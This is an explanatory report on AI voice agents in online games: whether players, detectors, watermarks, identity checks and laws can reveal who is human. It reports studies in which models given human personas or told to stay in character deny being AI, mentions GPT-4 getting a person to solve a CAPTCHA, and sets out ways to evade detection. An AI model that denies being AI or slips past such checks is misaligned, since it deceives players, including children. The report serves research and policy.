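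Reports connected with generative AI rose far more steeply over the same period, from 6,835 to 440,419. The category covers exploitation linked to generative AI in general, and the total doesn't separate voices from images or anything else. The figures show that AI has become a large part of the centre's work, but they don't show that synthetic speech has become a common tool for grooming.

### What young players might gain

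An agent could also help a lonely or anxious child. Most of the evidence for this comes from chat apps, and much of it covers how people use AI rather than whether it helps them.

Adults who use friend-like chatbots report feeling less lonely because they feel heard, according to research that Kim and colleagues cite. Children may feel the same, given the quarter who sometimes felt better understood by AI. But in Common Sense Media's survey, children who used AI daily rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for those who never used it. The difference is modest and could arise because unhappy children seek out AI, but it doesn't suggest that AI made up for whatever they were missing.

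Agents can also give young players practice in speaking. In the same survey, 40% of young AI users had used AI to practise conversations or social skills, as had 47% of those who found it hard to make friends. A game might suit this better than a chat app, because short calls such as "two behind the wall" give a shy child or a language learner something definite to say. They can also repeat a phrase to an agent as many times as they need. The survey did not measure whether the practice made children more confident with people.

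An AI teammate could spare children some of the abuse they meet in games. In Ofcom's research, 13% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had come across harmful content while playing an online game. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* mentions a 13-year-old boy who described reporting racist comments in the chat of *Roblox*, a platform where users play games made by other users. A child who played only with a well-filtered agent would encounter less of this abuse, though Vader's swearing shows that filters can fail. This benefit is plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

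However, the child might lose something by retreating. Among the Danish children who used Discord, 49% said it had helped them stay in touch with friends. An agent that replaced friends would put this benefit of playing with people at risk, but one that helped a nervous beginner become good enough to join a human squad might add to it. The silent bots in *PUBG* seem to have helped beginners in this way, at least for a while, but they were opponents and did not offer friendship.

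AI can also point children towards help. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support, as did 48% of those in this group who felt lonely at least sometimes. In a game, an agent might be the first to hear that a child is being bullied, but the voice systems that ended calls with a crying person would need to improve before anyone relied on them.

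These benefits don't obviously require the agent to pass as another child. A deliberately impersonal chatbot in Kim and colleagues' study kept reminding readers that it had no feelings, yet it still scored 3.88 out of 5 for helpfulness.

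## How could players find out who is human?

The easiest way to find out is to ask, but this doesn't work on an agent whose operator has told it to lie.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how often AI models say they are AI when asked. In *Disclosure by Design*, they put 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", to six models in writing. They also tested two of the six, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, in speech. They combined each question with 35 sets of instructions and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 tests per model in text. For speech, they asked in six synthetic voices, which brought the total to 42,000 per model. Only a plain statement such as "I'm an AI" counted as an admission.

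When instructed only to be a helpful assistant, most models admitted being AI almost every time, though EVI did so much less often. In text, most models admitted it less than half the time when given a persona with a name, sex and age. Adding a 200-word character description or an instruction to stay in character tended to lower the rate further. When instructed never to admit being AI, every model admitted it in fewer than 1.5% of written tests.

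The researchers wrote those questions themselves, all in English. For *RealityTest* (2026), the institute collected 3,152 questions from 784 people in 49 countries and five languages. Participants read or heard a scene, such as a call from a bank or a chat on a dating site, and gave what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% asked directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), 11% requested something like a video call, and 3% tried a trick such as telling it to ignore its instructions. The remaining 37% did not test the other party at all. Participants given the dating scene were especially reluctant to ask outright, probably because the question could offend a real person. It could also offend a teammate in a game, where "bot" is an insult for someone who plays badly.

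The researchers then asked 17 models the direct questions in writing and six in speech. Each model had a role to play but no instructions about admitting to being AI. Overall, the models admitted to being AI in 45% of their answers, claimed to be human in 35% and dodged the question in 20%. The table gives estimated admission rates for some of the models.

| Model | Text (%) | Speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
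| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.3 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.0 | – |
| GPT-Audio | – | 56.9 |
| Voxtral Small | 54.1 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.5 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | – |
| Mistral Large | 7.8 | – |

The four models tested in both speech and writing admitted to being AI less often in speech. Gausen and colleagues had found the opposite for GPT-4o, but the results may not conflict. In the later test, OpenAI's audio model also admitted it far more often than GPT-4o did in writing, so the difference may depend on the developer. Admission rates also varied by language, ranging in speech from 14% in Mandarin to 45% in French, but the models differed too much for this pattern to be reliable.

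The wording of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. Repeating a question word for word usually produced the same kind of answer, so a player who doubts a reply would do better to reword it.

### A teammate told to stay in character

If a publisher gives an AI squadmate a name and a backstory, and tells it to stay in character to make the game more fun, it may well deny being a bot when a player sincerely asks, even though nobody told it to lie. In *RealityTest*, even the best-performing models admitted being AI in only 52% to 78% of cases when given a role, and less often when told to stay in character. With the instruction "Never say you are AI", the range was 3% to 27%.

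Telling a model to "Always disclose you are AI when asked" does not work reliably. Gausen and colleagues found that the instruction helped some models and barely affected others. Even with this instruction, models that were also told to hide that they were AI admitted it less than 25% of the time. They suggest training models to be honest about being AI, or adding a filter that checks their answers. In a cascade, the filter could detect the question and replace a false answer before the synthetic voice reads it out. An outsider who wanted to deceive people would leave the filter out.

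Gausen and colleagues also distinguish questions about whether an agent is AI from questions about the role it is playing. Under their proposed rules, an agent playing a pirate can say it is a pirate, but must say it is AI if someone asks whether it is human. They treat "Are you a child?" as a question about a role. That is a poor rule for games with young players, because a child who asks "Max" whether he is really 12 probably wants to know whether Max is a real boy, and the agent could answer yes without breaking the rule.

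The more often agents admit to being AI when asked, the more informative a denial is. If 5% of speakers are AI and agents admit it 90% of the time, a denial reduces the chance that a speaker is AI from 5% to about 0.5%. If agents admit it only 5% of the time, the chance after a denial is still 4.8%. An admission is much stronger evidence, though a human teammate might say yes as a joke.

Players can also test a teammate without asking whether they are human. An order such as "Jump twice, then shoot the red barrel" is quick to give and check, but Tencent's AI teammate already follows orders like that. Schumacher and colleagues report that when pupils at a summer camp tried to spot their AI doubles, some noticed that the agents rarely accused anyone, while others voted out classmates for good spelling and grammar. An operator who learned of either clue could remove it with a line of instructions.

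### Four ways to label an agent

A label helps players who would never think to ask. A publisher could label its own agents in several ways.

| Form | Who notices it | Cost to immersion | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting badge by the name | Anyone looking at the squad list or the character | Small | It is missing from a separate voice app and from a recorded sound clip |
| An announcement before the match | Players who are present and paying attention | One short interruption | Latecomers miss it, and others forget which player it referred to |
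| A recognisable sound or voice | Anyone who can hear the agent, including in a clip | High, because it keeps recurring | Newcomers don't know what it means, and gunfire can cover it |
| An answer on request | The person who asks and anyone listening | None until somebody asks | Few people ask, and the agent may lie |

A badge and a sound would work well together because the badge reaches deaf players and the sound reaches blind ones. Only the sound would still identify the agent in a Discord call or a clip posted online, but it could quickly become annoying. A half-second tone before a one-second callout such as "two on the roof" would make it 50% longer. A slight, constant effect on the voice would add no time, but it would have to sound different from the synthetic voices that some disabled people use to speak.

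People also stop noticing labels they see all day. Gausen and colleagues point out that the chat apps Claude and Character.AI show their labels in small print, perhaps to preserve immersion. Labels that work well would create another problem, because players used to seeing badges on AI teammates may take a missing badge as proof that someone is human. This would make an outsider's unlabelled agent more convincing.

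### A trained judge

Software might detect agents that nobody has labelled. In the speech-to-speech Turing test, Li and colleagues asked nine general-purpose AI models to judge which recordings were human. The models were right 45% of the time on average, and the best was right 63% of the time, compared with 73% for human listeners. OpenAI's audio model judged almost every recording to be human.

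The researchers then trained their own judge, starting from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that can take in sound. It works in two steps. First, it scores a recording from 1 to 5 on each of the 18 features that human raters had used. For each feature k it calculates a number z_k and compares it with four cut-off points, C_1k to C_4k, which divide the five possible scores:

P(score ≤ i) = σ(C_ik − z_k)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A higher z_k makes a low, machine-like score less likely. In the second step, a simple classifier decides between human and machine by multiplying the 18 numbers by fixed weights and adding up the results, so anyone reviewing the decision can see which features led to it.

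The scoring step made a large difference, as a comparison with a version of the same model trained to give only the verdict shows.

| Speaker | Human listeners correct (%) | Model trained on verdicts only (%) | Judge with 18 scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 70 | 92 | 95 |
| An AI system in conversation | 84 | 63 | 97 |
| Text-to-speech reading a script | 64 | 10 | 93 |
| Overall | 73 | 57 | 96 |

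A judge with these error rates would still be too unreliable for automatic bans in a game, given the harm a false accusation does to a player. If 5% of voices were AI, about half of the voices it flagged would belong to people. Human listeners would do far worse, with only 13% of their accusations correct by the earlier estimate.

The test was also easier than spotting an AI during a match. The recordings were longer and tidier than squad chat, and they came from the same collection as the training examples. When Li and colleagues tried the judge on noisy telephone calls, it got 63 of 64 right. But all the speakers in those calls were human, so the result doesn't show whether the judge could detect an AI in noisy audio.

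### Short, noisy and live speech

Other detectors look for traces that speech software leaves in the sound, and they do well on clean clips. The one that Müller and Choong compared with their players was right 94.5% of the time, but only about 84% of the time on speech from two newer types of generator.

Researchers usually describe such detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of real voices the detector wrongly flags equals the share of fake voices it misses. Random guessing gives a rate of 50%.

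Deepfake detectors can work even on short clips. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting*, built one for the opening "Hi" of a phone call and tested it on audio with compression and lost data. Its average error rate was 0.4% with two seconds of speech, 1.5% with one second and 3.4% with half a second.

Unfamiliar voices are harder to check. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight ready-made detectors on ten recent speech systems, using clips of up to four seconds. The best had an error rate of 29%, and four did about as badly as guessing or worse. MP3 compression raised the best detector's error rate from 27% to 48%, while added hiss lowered it to 17%. These changes suggest that the detector relied on fragile traces in the sound.

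In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to voice chat in games. They sent real and synthetic speech through seven communication apps, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. These apps suppress noise, cancel echoes and compress the sound, which can erase the traces a detector needs. A detector trained on clean recordings had an error rate of 5.4% on clean speech and 13.8% on speech that had passed through the apps. At the higher rate, if 5% of voices were AI, about three quarters of the voices it flagged would be human.

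Training on transmitted speech reduced the error to 8.4%. The researchers' method reduced it to 6.8% by teaching the detector to rely on patterns that stay stable across whole speech sounds. These patterns survive transmission better than fine acoustic detail. Background noise undid much of the gain, raising the method's average error across clean and transmitted speech from 3.9% to between 9.3% and 13.4%. With keyboard noise, which many players' microphones pick up, the error was 9.5%. The study did not test Discord or gunfire, but *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) notes that a short non-speech sound laid over synthetic speech can bring a leading detector's performance close to guessing.

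Compression can also cause detectors to flag real people as fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) examines neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress speech and rebuild it at the other end. These codecs made detectors much less accurate, and one common way of training detectors led them to misclassify more real voices as fake. A player could therefore be suspected of being an AI because of the app they use.

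*FEND* (Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva, 2026) describes a detector for live phone calls that avoids some of these problems by analysing timing. It is meant to identify whether a person, a voicemail greeting or another AI has answered a call from a company's voice agent. The researchers first tried five measurements of the sound itself, but four failed a basic check because they differed too much between two collections of purely human speech. A detector built on those four might have learned to recognise the recording conditions instead of the AI. Any detector that learns from recordings made in different places carries this risk.

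The gaps between words worked better, because people pause to think and breathe while synthetic speech keeps going. On held-out calls, timing alone caught 77% of the AI voices at a setting meant to flag no more than 5% of people. The complete system, which also looked for voicemail phrases and beeps, labeled only 7 of 241 people as machines. Of the 35 AI voices, it labeled 16 as AI, 18 as voicemail and one as human.

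The result of 34 out of 35 may not hold in games, though it would be excellent for a player who only wants to know whether a person is there. Those AI voices were call-screening assistants, apparently all from one product, and an AI agent chatting as a teammate is unlikely to sound like voicemail. Timing also requires enough speech to measure. Only 62 of the 481 people in the full sample began with at least four words that the software could time, and players often say less than that. An operator could also add pauses to an agent's speech.

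A more basic limit of all these sound detectors is that they look for synthetic sound, which a human player can also produce. Sharma and Wang included voice-conversion software in their tests, and with one such program, Seed-VC, no detector had an error rate below 41%. The detectors might well miss an adult using it to sound like a child, but they might flag a player who cannot speak and types into ordinary text-to-speech software.

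### Watermarks in generated speech

An audio watermark lets a program identify an AI voice without guessing. As the speech software produces the voice, it makes tiny, inaudible changes to the sound in a pattern that represents a string of ones and zeros. A program that knows the scheme can search the sound for that pattern. If the program finds it, the game can show an AI label.

The watermark's pattern has to survive voice chat. It can survive ordinary compression. The method in *VocBulwark* (2026) preserved 99.7% of the ones and zeros through Opus, a format that internet calls often use. An older method preserved only 62%, not much better than the 50% that guessing would give. Neural codecs and noise removal are harder to survive. *CRAW* (2026) reports that existing watermarks added after the speech is made fail almost completely under both, and proposes a sturdier one. *Cross-Codec Robustness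 in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that a watermark that survives one neural codec may fail with another it was not trained on. A publisher would need to test its watermark on its own voice chat, and again after every update to the noise filter.

If a player's voice carries a watermark, software made the voice, but a person may still have chosen the words. A voice without a watermark isn't necessarily human, because an outsider can use speech software that doesn't add one.

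The privacy risk depends on what the watermark contains. One that only marks a voice as generated reveals little, but *NeuMark* (2026) explains that a watermark can also carry a message specific to one user. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that a checker can read such hidden information without a separate record. Anyone with the right program could then link a player's clips from different games and accounts, which would make it easier for a stalker to follow someone who had started using a generated voice to escape them.

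### Proof that a person is there

A game could instead ask players to prove that they are people. Puzzles are weak proof, since GPT-4 once got a person to solve one for it. A stronger check happens outside the game and goes roughly like this:

1. The player shows an identity document or scans their face with a company or public body that issues proofs.
2. The issuer makes sure that this person does not already have a proof, then gives them a digitally signed token.
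3. The game checks the signature and marks the player's account as belonging to a person.

With suitable cryptography, the game company learns only that a real person holds the token, and the issuer doesn't learn which game that person plays. The token can also produce a different identifier for each game, so companies can't match up a player's accounts.

The main privacy risk comes earlier, when the issuer collects the document or scan. The issuer has to keep some data derived from it to stop people from getting two tokens, and people can't change their faces if that data leaks. Many children have no suitable document, and their parents may not want a company to scan them. In a badly designed system, the issuer could also record every game in which someone uses their token.

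Tokens would help by limiting how many verified accounts one operator could run. To run a thousand agents on a thousand verified accounts, an operator with one token would have to buy or borrow the rest from other people.

A verified account does not show who is speaking. Suppose Alice proves in January that she is a person. In March she logs in, starts an AI agent and replaces her microphone with a virtual audio device, a program that passes any sound to the game as if someone had spoken it. Xue and colleagues used such a device to play synthetic speech into the apps they tested. The mark on Alice's account still correctly shows that a person opened it, but her teammates are talking to software. She could also sell the account or let the agent play while she is away.

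Checking more often helps only a little. A face scan before every match would show that Alice was at her computer, but not that the voice was hers. Requiring a microphone that signs its own recordings would block virtual devices, but Alice could still play an AI voice into it through a loudspeaker. The requirement would also exclude players who need software to speak. A publisher that verifies accounts should therefore call them "verified accounts" and not promise a human voice.

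### People who speak through a generated voice

When a player uses a generated voice because of a disability or to avoid abuse, a person still decides what to say. Labeling that player as AI would be wrong, even if a detector correctly identified the voice as synthetic.

A fair label would show whether a player is a person or an AI agent, without revealing how they produce their voice. Agents would carry an "AI player" mark, and human players would all be labelled the same way, whether their voices were natural or generated. A public "generated voice" mark would also be accurate, but it would tell strangers that a player might be disabled or hiding something, and invite questions the player used the voice to avoid.

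Publishers could most easily vouch for players who type and use a synthetic voice when the game itself provides the voice, as in Activision's patent application. The server would identify which account had typed the words, so the publisher could confirm that the player was human without revealing how they spoke. Players who use outside software could register it privately with the publisher. If a detector later flagged them, staff could check privately before closing their account or labeling them as AI.

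That check should confirm that a player is human without requiring proof of a disability. Asking for medical records would be much more intrusive than the label itself, and people avoiding harassment would have none to show. A short exchange with a staff member could be enough if players had plenty of time to reply, since some people need a minute or more to compose a sentence. An operator could cheat by answering in person and then letting an agent play. Limiting each person to one verified account would at least stop one operator from doing this hundreds of times.

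A mark that identifies a player as human also must not suggest that the player is safe, so a game that puts children and strangers together needs a separate age check.

Some players will fall between the two marks. A game might scream automatically for a silent player, who did not choose to scream. Another player might pick "yes" from a menu and let a language model turn it into a warm, joking reply. That player is a person, but a teammate who enjoys the joke is responding partly to a program. A publisher that used only two marks would have to decide how much of the talking a player must do to count as the speaker.

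## What do laws and platform rules require?

Since 2 August 2026, a publisher that puts a talking AI agent into multiplayer matches in the European Union has generally had to tell players that it is an AI. California often doesn't require this disclosure, as long as the agent talks only about the game. Neither place has a law written for AI players, so the requirements depend on how chatbot rules apply to them.

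### The duty to disclose in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that they know it is an AI. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under their own name. A Korean or American publisher is covered if it offers its agent in the EU.

Providers don't have to disclose that a character is AI if this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. In draft guidance in May, the European Commission (2026) gave AI characters "in a videogame" as an example of an obvious case, with no conditions. The example in the final version, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), covers only NPCs in single-player games where no other person could take part, and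 only if every user, including children, can tell that the character is AI.

That doesn't settle every case in a multiplayer game. Epic could still argue that nobody takes Darth Vader for another player. But the Commission requires that "almost no doubt" remain, and it treats a human-sounding voice as a reason for doubt. A provider also can't rely on the exception if the public includes children to whom the AI is less obvious. A games lawyer writing for Chambers also says the duty depends on who actually plays the game. An AI squadmate with an ordinary name and a young voice would be very hard to call obvious.

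Under the guidance, a line in the terms of use is not enough to comply, nor is a general statement that a service uses AI, an inaudible watermark or a distinctive tone on its own. Voice agents should identify themselves as AI at the start. One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where children are involved or users may become attached to the agent. Everyone who interacts with the agent must get the notice, so a label visible only to the agent's owner would not cover the rest of the squad. A friend who only overhears the agent is probably not interacting with it.

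An agent must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks what it is, which the May draft only encouraged. Many models deny being AI when assigned a human role, so a publisher that gives its agent a backstory would have to test for such denials.

It is harder to tell whether the law covers silent bots. The Commission counts an exchange of actions as interaction, so an opponent that reacts to a player's movements could qualify without speaking. But the law covers only AI systems, which probably include bots that learned to play from data but not those that follow rules written entirely by programmers. The law could therefore apply to one bot but not to another that looks the same to a player.

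This rule doesn't require players who speak through a generated voice to say so, because their teammates are dealing with a person. The guidance also exempts assistive speech technology from a separate duty to mark AI-generated sound in a form software can read, as long as the technology only conveys what a disabled person wants to say.

Systems used only for research are also exempt from the notice requirement. The Commission gives the example of an experiment on whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. A European version of Cicero's anonymous *Diplomacy* games might qualify, although research ethics rules would still apply.

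The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the duty to disclose. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027. It also gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking generated content, and that date has passed. If players hear generated speech once and nobody records it, the provider may omit the mark when adding one isn't technically feasible, but must still tell players that the speech is AI.

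A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities enforce most of the rules, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

### California's two kinds of bot

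California's 2019 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Disclosing that it is a bot is a complete defence. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a bot as an automated account designed to mimic or behave like a person's account.

An agent could break this law by posing as a human fan and lying about an outfit to sell it. Posing as a 12-year-old to make friends would not break it, however serious the deception, unless the agent was also trying to make a sale or influence a vote. The law applies only on platforms with at least 10 million monthly US users, so it covers the biggest games but leaves out many others.

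California's newer law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. If a reasonable person would mistake such a chatbot for a human, its operator must give clear notice that it isn't one. Operators also need a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. When they know a user is a minor, they must say that the chatbot is AI and repeat this at least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

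SB 243 excludes a video game bot only if the bot is a feature of the game and limits its replies to the game. The bot must also be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to "maintain a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the video game".

A callout such as "Sniper on the ridge" is plainly within the exclusion. The case is less clear when a player says, "I failed a maths test today," and the agent answers, "Ouch. Let's win this one." On a strict reading, that reply goes beyond the game. On a looser reading, one passing remark is not a dialogue, and the agent stays within the exclusion by returning to the match. An agent that can ask what went wrong, remember the answer and bring up the next test a week later falls outside the exclusion on either reading.

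Sadness is different because an agent can break the ban on discussing mental health without holding a dialogue. A player who says "I'm gutted we lost" is talking about the game, but one who says "I've been sad for weeks" probably isn't. An agent that can discuss the second remark would lose the exclusion, even if it did so only once. No court appears to have decided where the line between such remarks falls.

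The test also depends on what the agent can do, not what its publisher intended. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims makes the same point about the law's definition of a companion. A language model can talk about almost anything unless something stops it, so the exclusion depends on how well the publisher's filters work. Players soon got around Vader's filters. If they could as easily get an AI teammate to discuss their parents' divorce, its publisher would struggle to show that the teammate was unable to discuss such things.

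An agent that hears a child mention self-harm and gives a helpline number could lose the exclusion, because it has arguably discussed self-harm. Its publisher could then be subject to the whole law. An agent that ignores the remark and answers "Enemy spotted" keeps the exclusion. A court might well interpret the law differently, but a cautious publisher could still prefer the agent that ignores the child.

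An agent that loses the exclusion must still meet the main definition to count as a companion. An announcer that chats about the weather and forgets everyone after each match may not be able to sustain a relationship. PUBG Ally is a much stronger candidate because it remembers personal details and past matches. The factors in New York's companion law also include whether a chatbot remembers users and starts conversations unprompted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Ally does both, at least during a game.

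### Adam's Law

In September 2026, California passed stricter rules to protect children. The rules are named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion, so the video game exclusion still applies. For agents that the exclusion doesn't cover, most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027.

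By default, a companion will have to forget past conversations with a child and limit the child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable steps to stop the companion from claiming to be human or to have feelings, praising the child excessively, discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. These behaviors are much of what could make an AI teammate hard to stop playing with.

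The daily limit will not be simple to apply to a match, because it counts time spent "chatting" and an agent in a two-hour session may speak for only five minutes. If the whole session counts, a child could use up the day's allowance in a few matches. The default on memory is clearer, and would remove the feature that Krafton says made players treat Ally as a lasting teammate.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors. Since California laws normally take effect on 1 January, those duties appear to end six months before their replacements begin. The general requirement to notify users who might be misled would remain in force.

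### South Korea, China and Washington

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative AI. They must also label generated sound, images or video that people could mistake for real. These rules cover Krafton's talking teammate in South Korea, but probably not an older, silent bot that generates no content. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

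Since September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated content, including speech. The national standard accepts a spoken notice or a rhythm of short and long sounds that spells "AI" in Morse code, a rare official example of an audible label that a game could use. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally. The draft required a prominent notice that the user was not talking to a person, a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a guardian's consent before minors could use AI for emotional companionship. A talking teammate could fall under such rules if it offered friendship, but an agent that only called out enemies probably would not.

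US federal law does not generally require anyone to reveal that a player is AI. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children (Fortune, 2025). It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test for harm, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. None was primarily a game publisher. The inquiry creates no rules, but the FTC could use the information it gathers to bring cases. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced the following month, proposed banning AI companions for minors.

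Older federal powers may matter more to games. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which could include a publisher presenting an AI as a human player if that affected what players bought. Companies also need a parent's consent before collecting personal information, including voice recordings, from children under 13. In 2022, the FTC objected that *Fortnite* connected children to strangers with voice chat switched on. Under the settlement, Epic had to turn voice and text chat off by default for children and teenagers. This default also stops an outsider's AI agent from talking to them, at least until somebody changes the setting.

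### Platform rules

Platforms can act faster than regulators because they control the accounts, but their rules mostly deal with cheating, AI-generated content and age. The table compares the rules most relevant to synthetic players.

| Platform | AI characters and labels | Automated accounts | Age checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox | Creators answer for what AI in their games produces | Bans cheating and exploits | Face scan or identity document before chatting |
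| *Fortnite* | Presents some characters as AI but does not mark ordinary bots during a match | Bans unauthorised software that gives an advantage | Mainly the birth date a player enters, with parental consent for younger children |
| Steam | Developers declare AI-generated content on the game's store page | Bans cheating, and largely leaves agents to each game's publisher | Minimum age of 13, mainly on the user's word |
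| Discord | Registered bots carry an "App" tag | Bans automating an ordinary user's account | Face scan or identity document for some features in some countries |

Roblox has the strictest age check of the four. Since January 2026, it has required users worldwide to pass the check before they can chat, and it generally limits conversations to people of similar ages. Like other account checks, though, it doesn't show who is speaking later. Roblox's content rules also don't appear to require a standard badge to distinguish AI characters from players.

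Epic has used bots in *Fortnite* since 2019, when it said that they would behave much like normal players. It has no general rule that tells players which opponents are bots. The game keeps the last few minutes of voice chat on players' devices so that players can attach the recording to a report. Someone who heard a suspicious agent could submit what it said as evidence if they acted quickly.

Buyers can read Steam's AI declaration on the store page before they download a game. If a game generates content while people play, its developer must also describe the safeguards against illegal output. But the declaration doesn't identify who is speaking in a match, and it can't cover an agent brought in by someone other than the developer.

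Discord comes closest to labelling automated accounts, but its tag appears only if the developer registers the agent as an app. An operator who wants to deceive people will use an ordinary account instead. That breaks Discord's rules, but the company has to detect the account before it can enforce them. In early 2026, Discord announced worldwide age checks, then postponed them after users objected, partly over privacy.

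### Three cases

The law is clearest about an agent that a publisher runs openly, and weakest where an outsider runs one in secret.

| Case | Who has to disclose | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher's labelled teammate | The publisher in the EU and South Korea, and in California if the agent is a companion that could mislead users | EU and Korean authorities; injured users in California |
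| A publisher's unlabelled talking opponent | The publisher in the EU and South Korea, but often nobody in California | EU and Korean authorities; the FTC in some cases |
| An outsider's agent on a human account in a child's match | The company that made the agent, if there is one | The game's publisher, by closing the account; regulators, if they can identify the maker |

A publisher that offers a teammate like PUBG Ally in Europe with a clear label has done most of what Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires. It must also make the notice understandable to children and ensure that the agent says it is an AI when somebody asks. If the agent later joins ordinary matches, every squadmate needs to know that it is an AI. In California, the label would satisfy SB 243's rule on misleading users, but the publisher would still need a procedure for responding to mentions of self-harm if the agent can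 chat about topics beyond the game.

A publisher that gives an unlabelled opponent a human voice to taunt players after each kill would very probably break Article 50 in the EU, since players could easily take the opponent for a person. In California, SB 243 excludes an opponent that can only talk about the match, and the 2019 law doesn't apply because the opponent isn't selling anything or seeking votes. A player who felt cheated could complain under general consumer law, but would have to show more than the missing label. The publisher could therefore label the opponent in the EU but not in California.

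Agents that outsiders bring into a game are the hardest case. European guidance says that a company selling an agent to play on its customers' accounts must design it to disclose that it is AI, and on whose behalf it acts, wherever it is likely to meet people. A customer who runs the agent for fun has no separate duty under Article 50. A hobbyist who builds an agent at home from a language model and a synthetic voice might legally count as its provider, but the guidance doesn't address this case, and regulators are unlikely to search for such hobbyists.

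California's game exclusion wouldn't cover an agent that an outsider brings into a game, because the agent isn't a feature of the game. But SB 243 places its duties on whoever makes a companion chatbot available to users, and that wording doesn't fit well with someone who secretly sends an agent into a match. The 2019 law would apply only if the agent was used to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

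None of the AI-specific laws in these places clearly makes a game's publisher responsible for an agent it doesn't know about. The Commission treats services that only carry other people's AI content as outside Article 50, though it encourages them to help users recognise that content. Yet only the publisher can remove the agent during a match, and it will often have to rely on a player's report. A child who thinks the agent is a friend has no reason to report it. If an adult uses the agent to groom the child, criminal law applies whether or not anyone labelled the voice as AI.

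### The dispute over mandatory labels

Most of the public argument has been about companion chatbots rather than games. TechNet, a technology lobby group, opposed SB 243, saying it would stifle innovation (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A few months later, a state senator proposed strengthening the law's rules on sexual content. A coalition including TechNet replied that there was "no demonstrated need" and that legislators should first see how the original law worked. Among the proposal's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a campaign group, argued that immersive conversations become hard to tell from human ones, which makes it harder to judge what the chatbot says. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) records both arguments.

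Nobody has measured how much harm unlabelled talking agents do in games, so the demand for evidence is partly reasonable. But usually only the publisher knows which of its players are AI. If it can withhold that information until somebody proves harm, outsiders may never be able to prove it.

Some objections to other AI rules have little bearing on labels that identify AI players. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill because it might have kept minors from using chatbots altogether, and argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. A label wouldn't keep minors out, and it would arguably help them learn. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, has said that AI tags make no sense in game stores because nearly all games will soon involve AI. That is a reasonable complaint about a tag that covers both background textures and talking characters, but a player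 who wants to know whether a teammate is human is asking a much narrower question.

Child-safety groups have mostly complained that the rules are too weak. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California withdrew their support for SB 243 over what they called its "industry-friendly exemptions", and Common Sense Media's founder called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported Adam's Law, so the industry is not united against regulation.

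The game industry's best argument against labeling AI players is that labels can spoil something players enjoy, such as the belief that they have beaten a person. But a publisher that profits from longer play has a conflict of interest in deciding that players are better off deceived. Constant notices would also interrupt play, though a badge in the squad list would avoid most of the interruption.

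The objection is stronger when players have chosen to be deceived. In a party game about finding the AI among the humans, a badge would give away the answer, and so would an agent that had to admit it was an AI when asked. The European guidance, taken literally, seems to forbid such a game outside research. A regulator could reasonably accept a notice at the start saying that three of the six players are AI, and still apply the stricter rule to an ordinary shooter.
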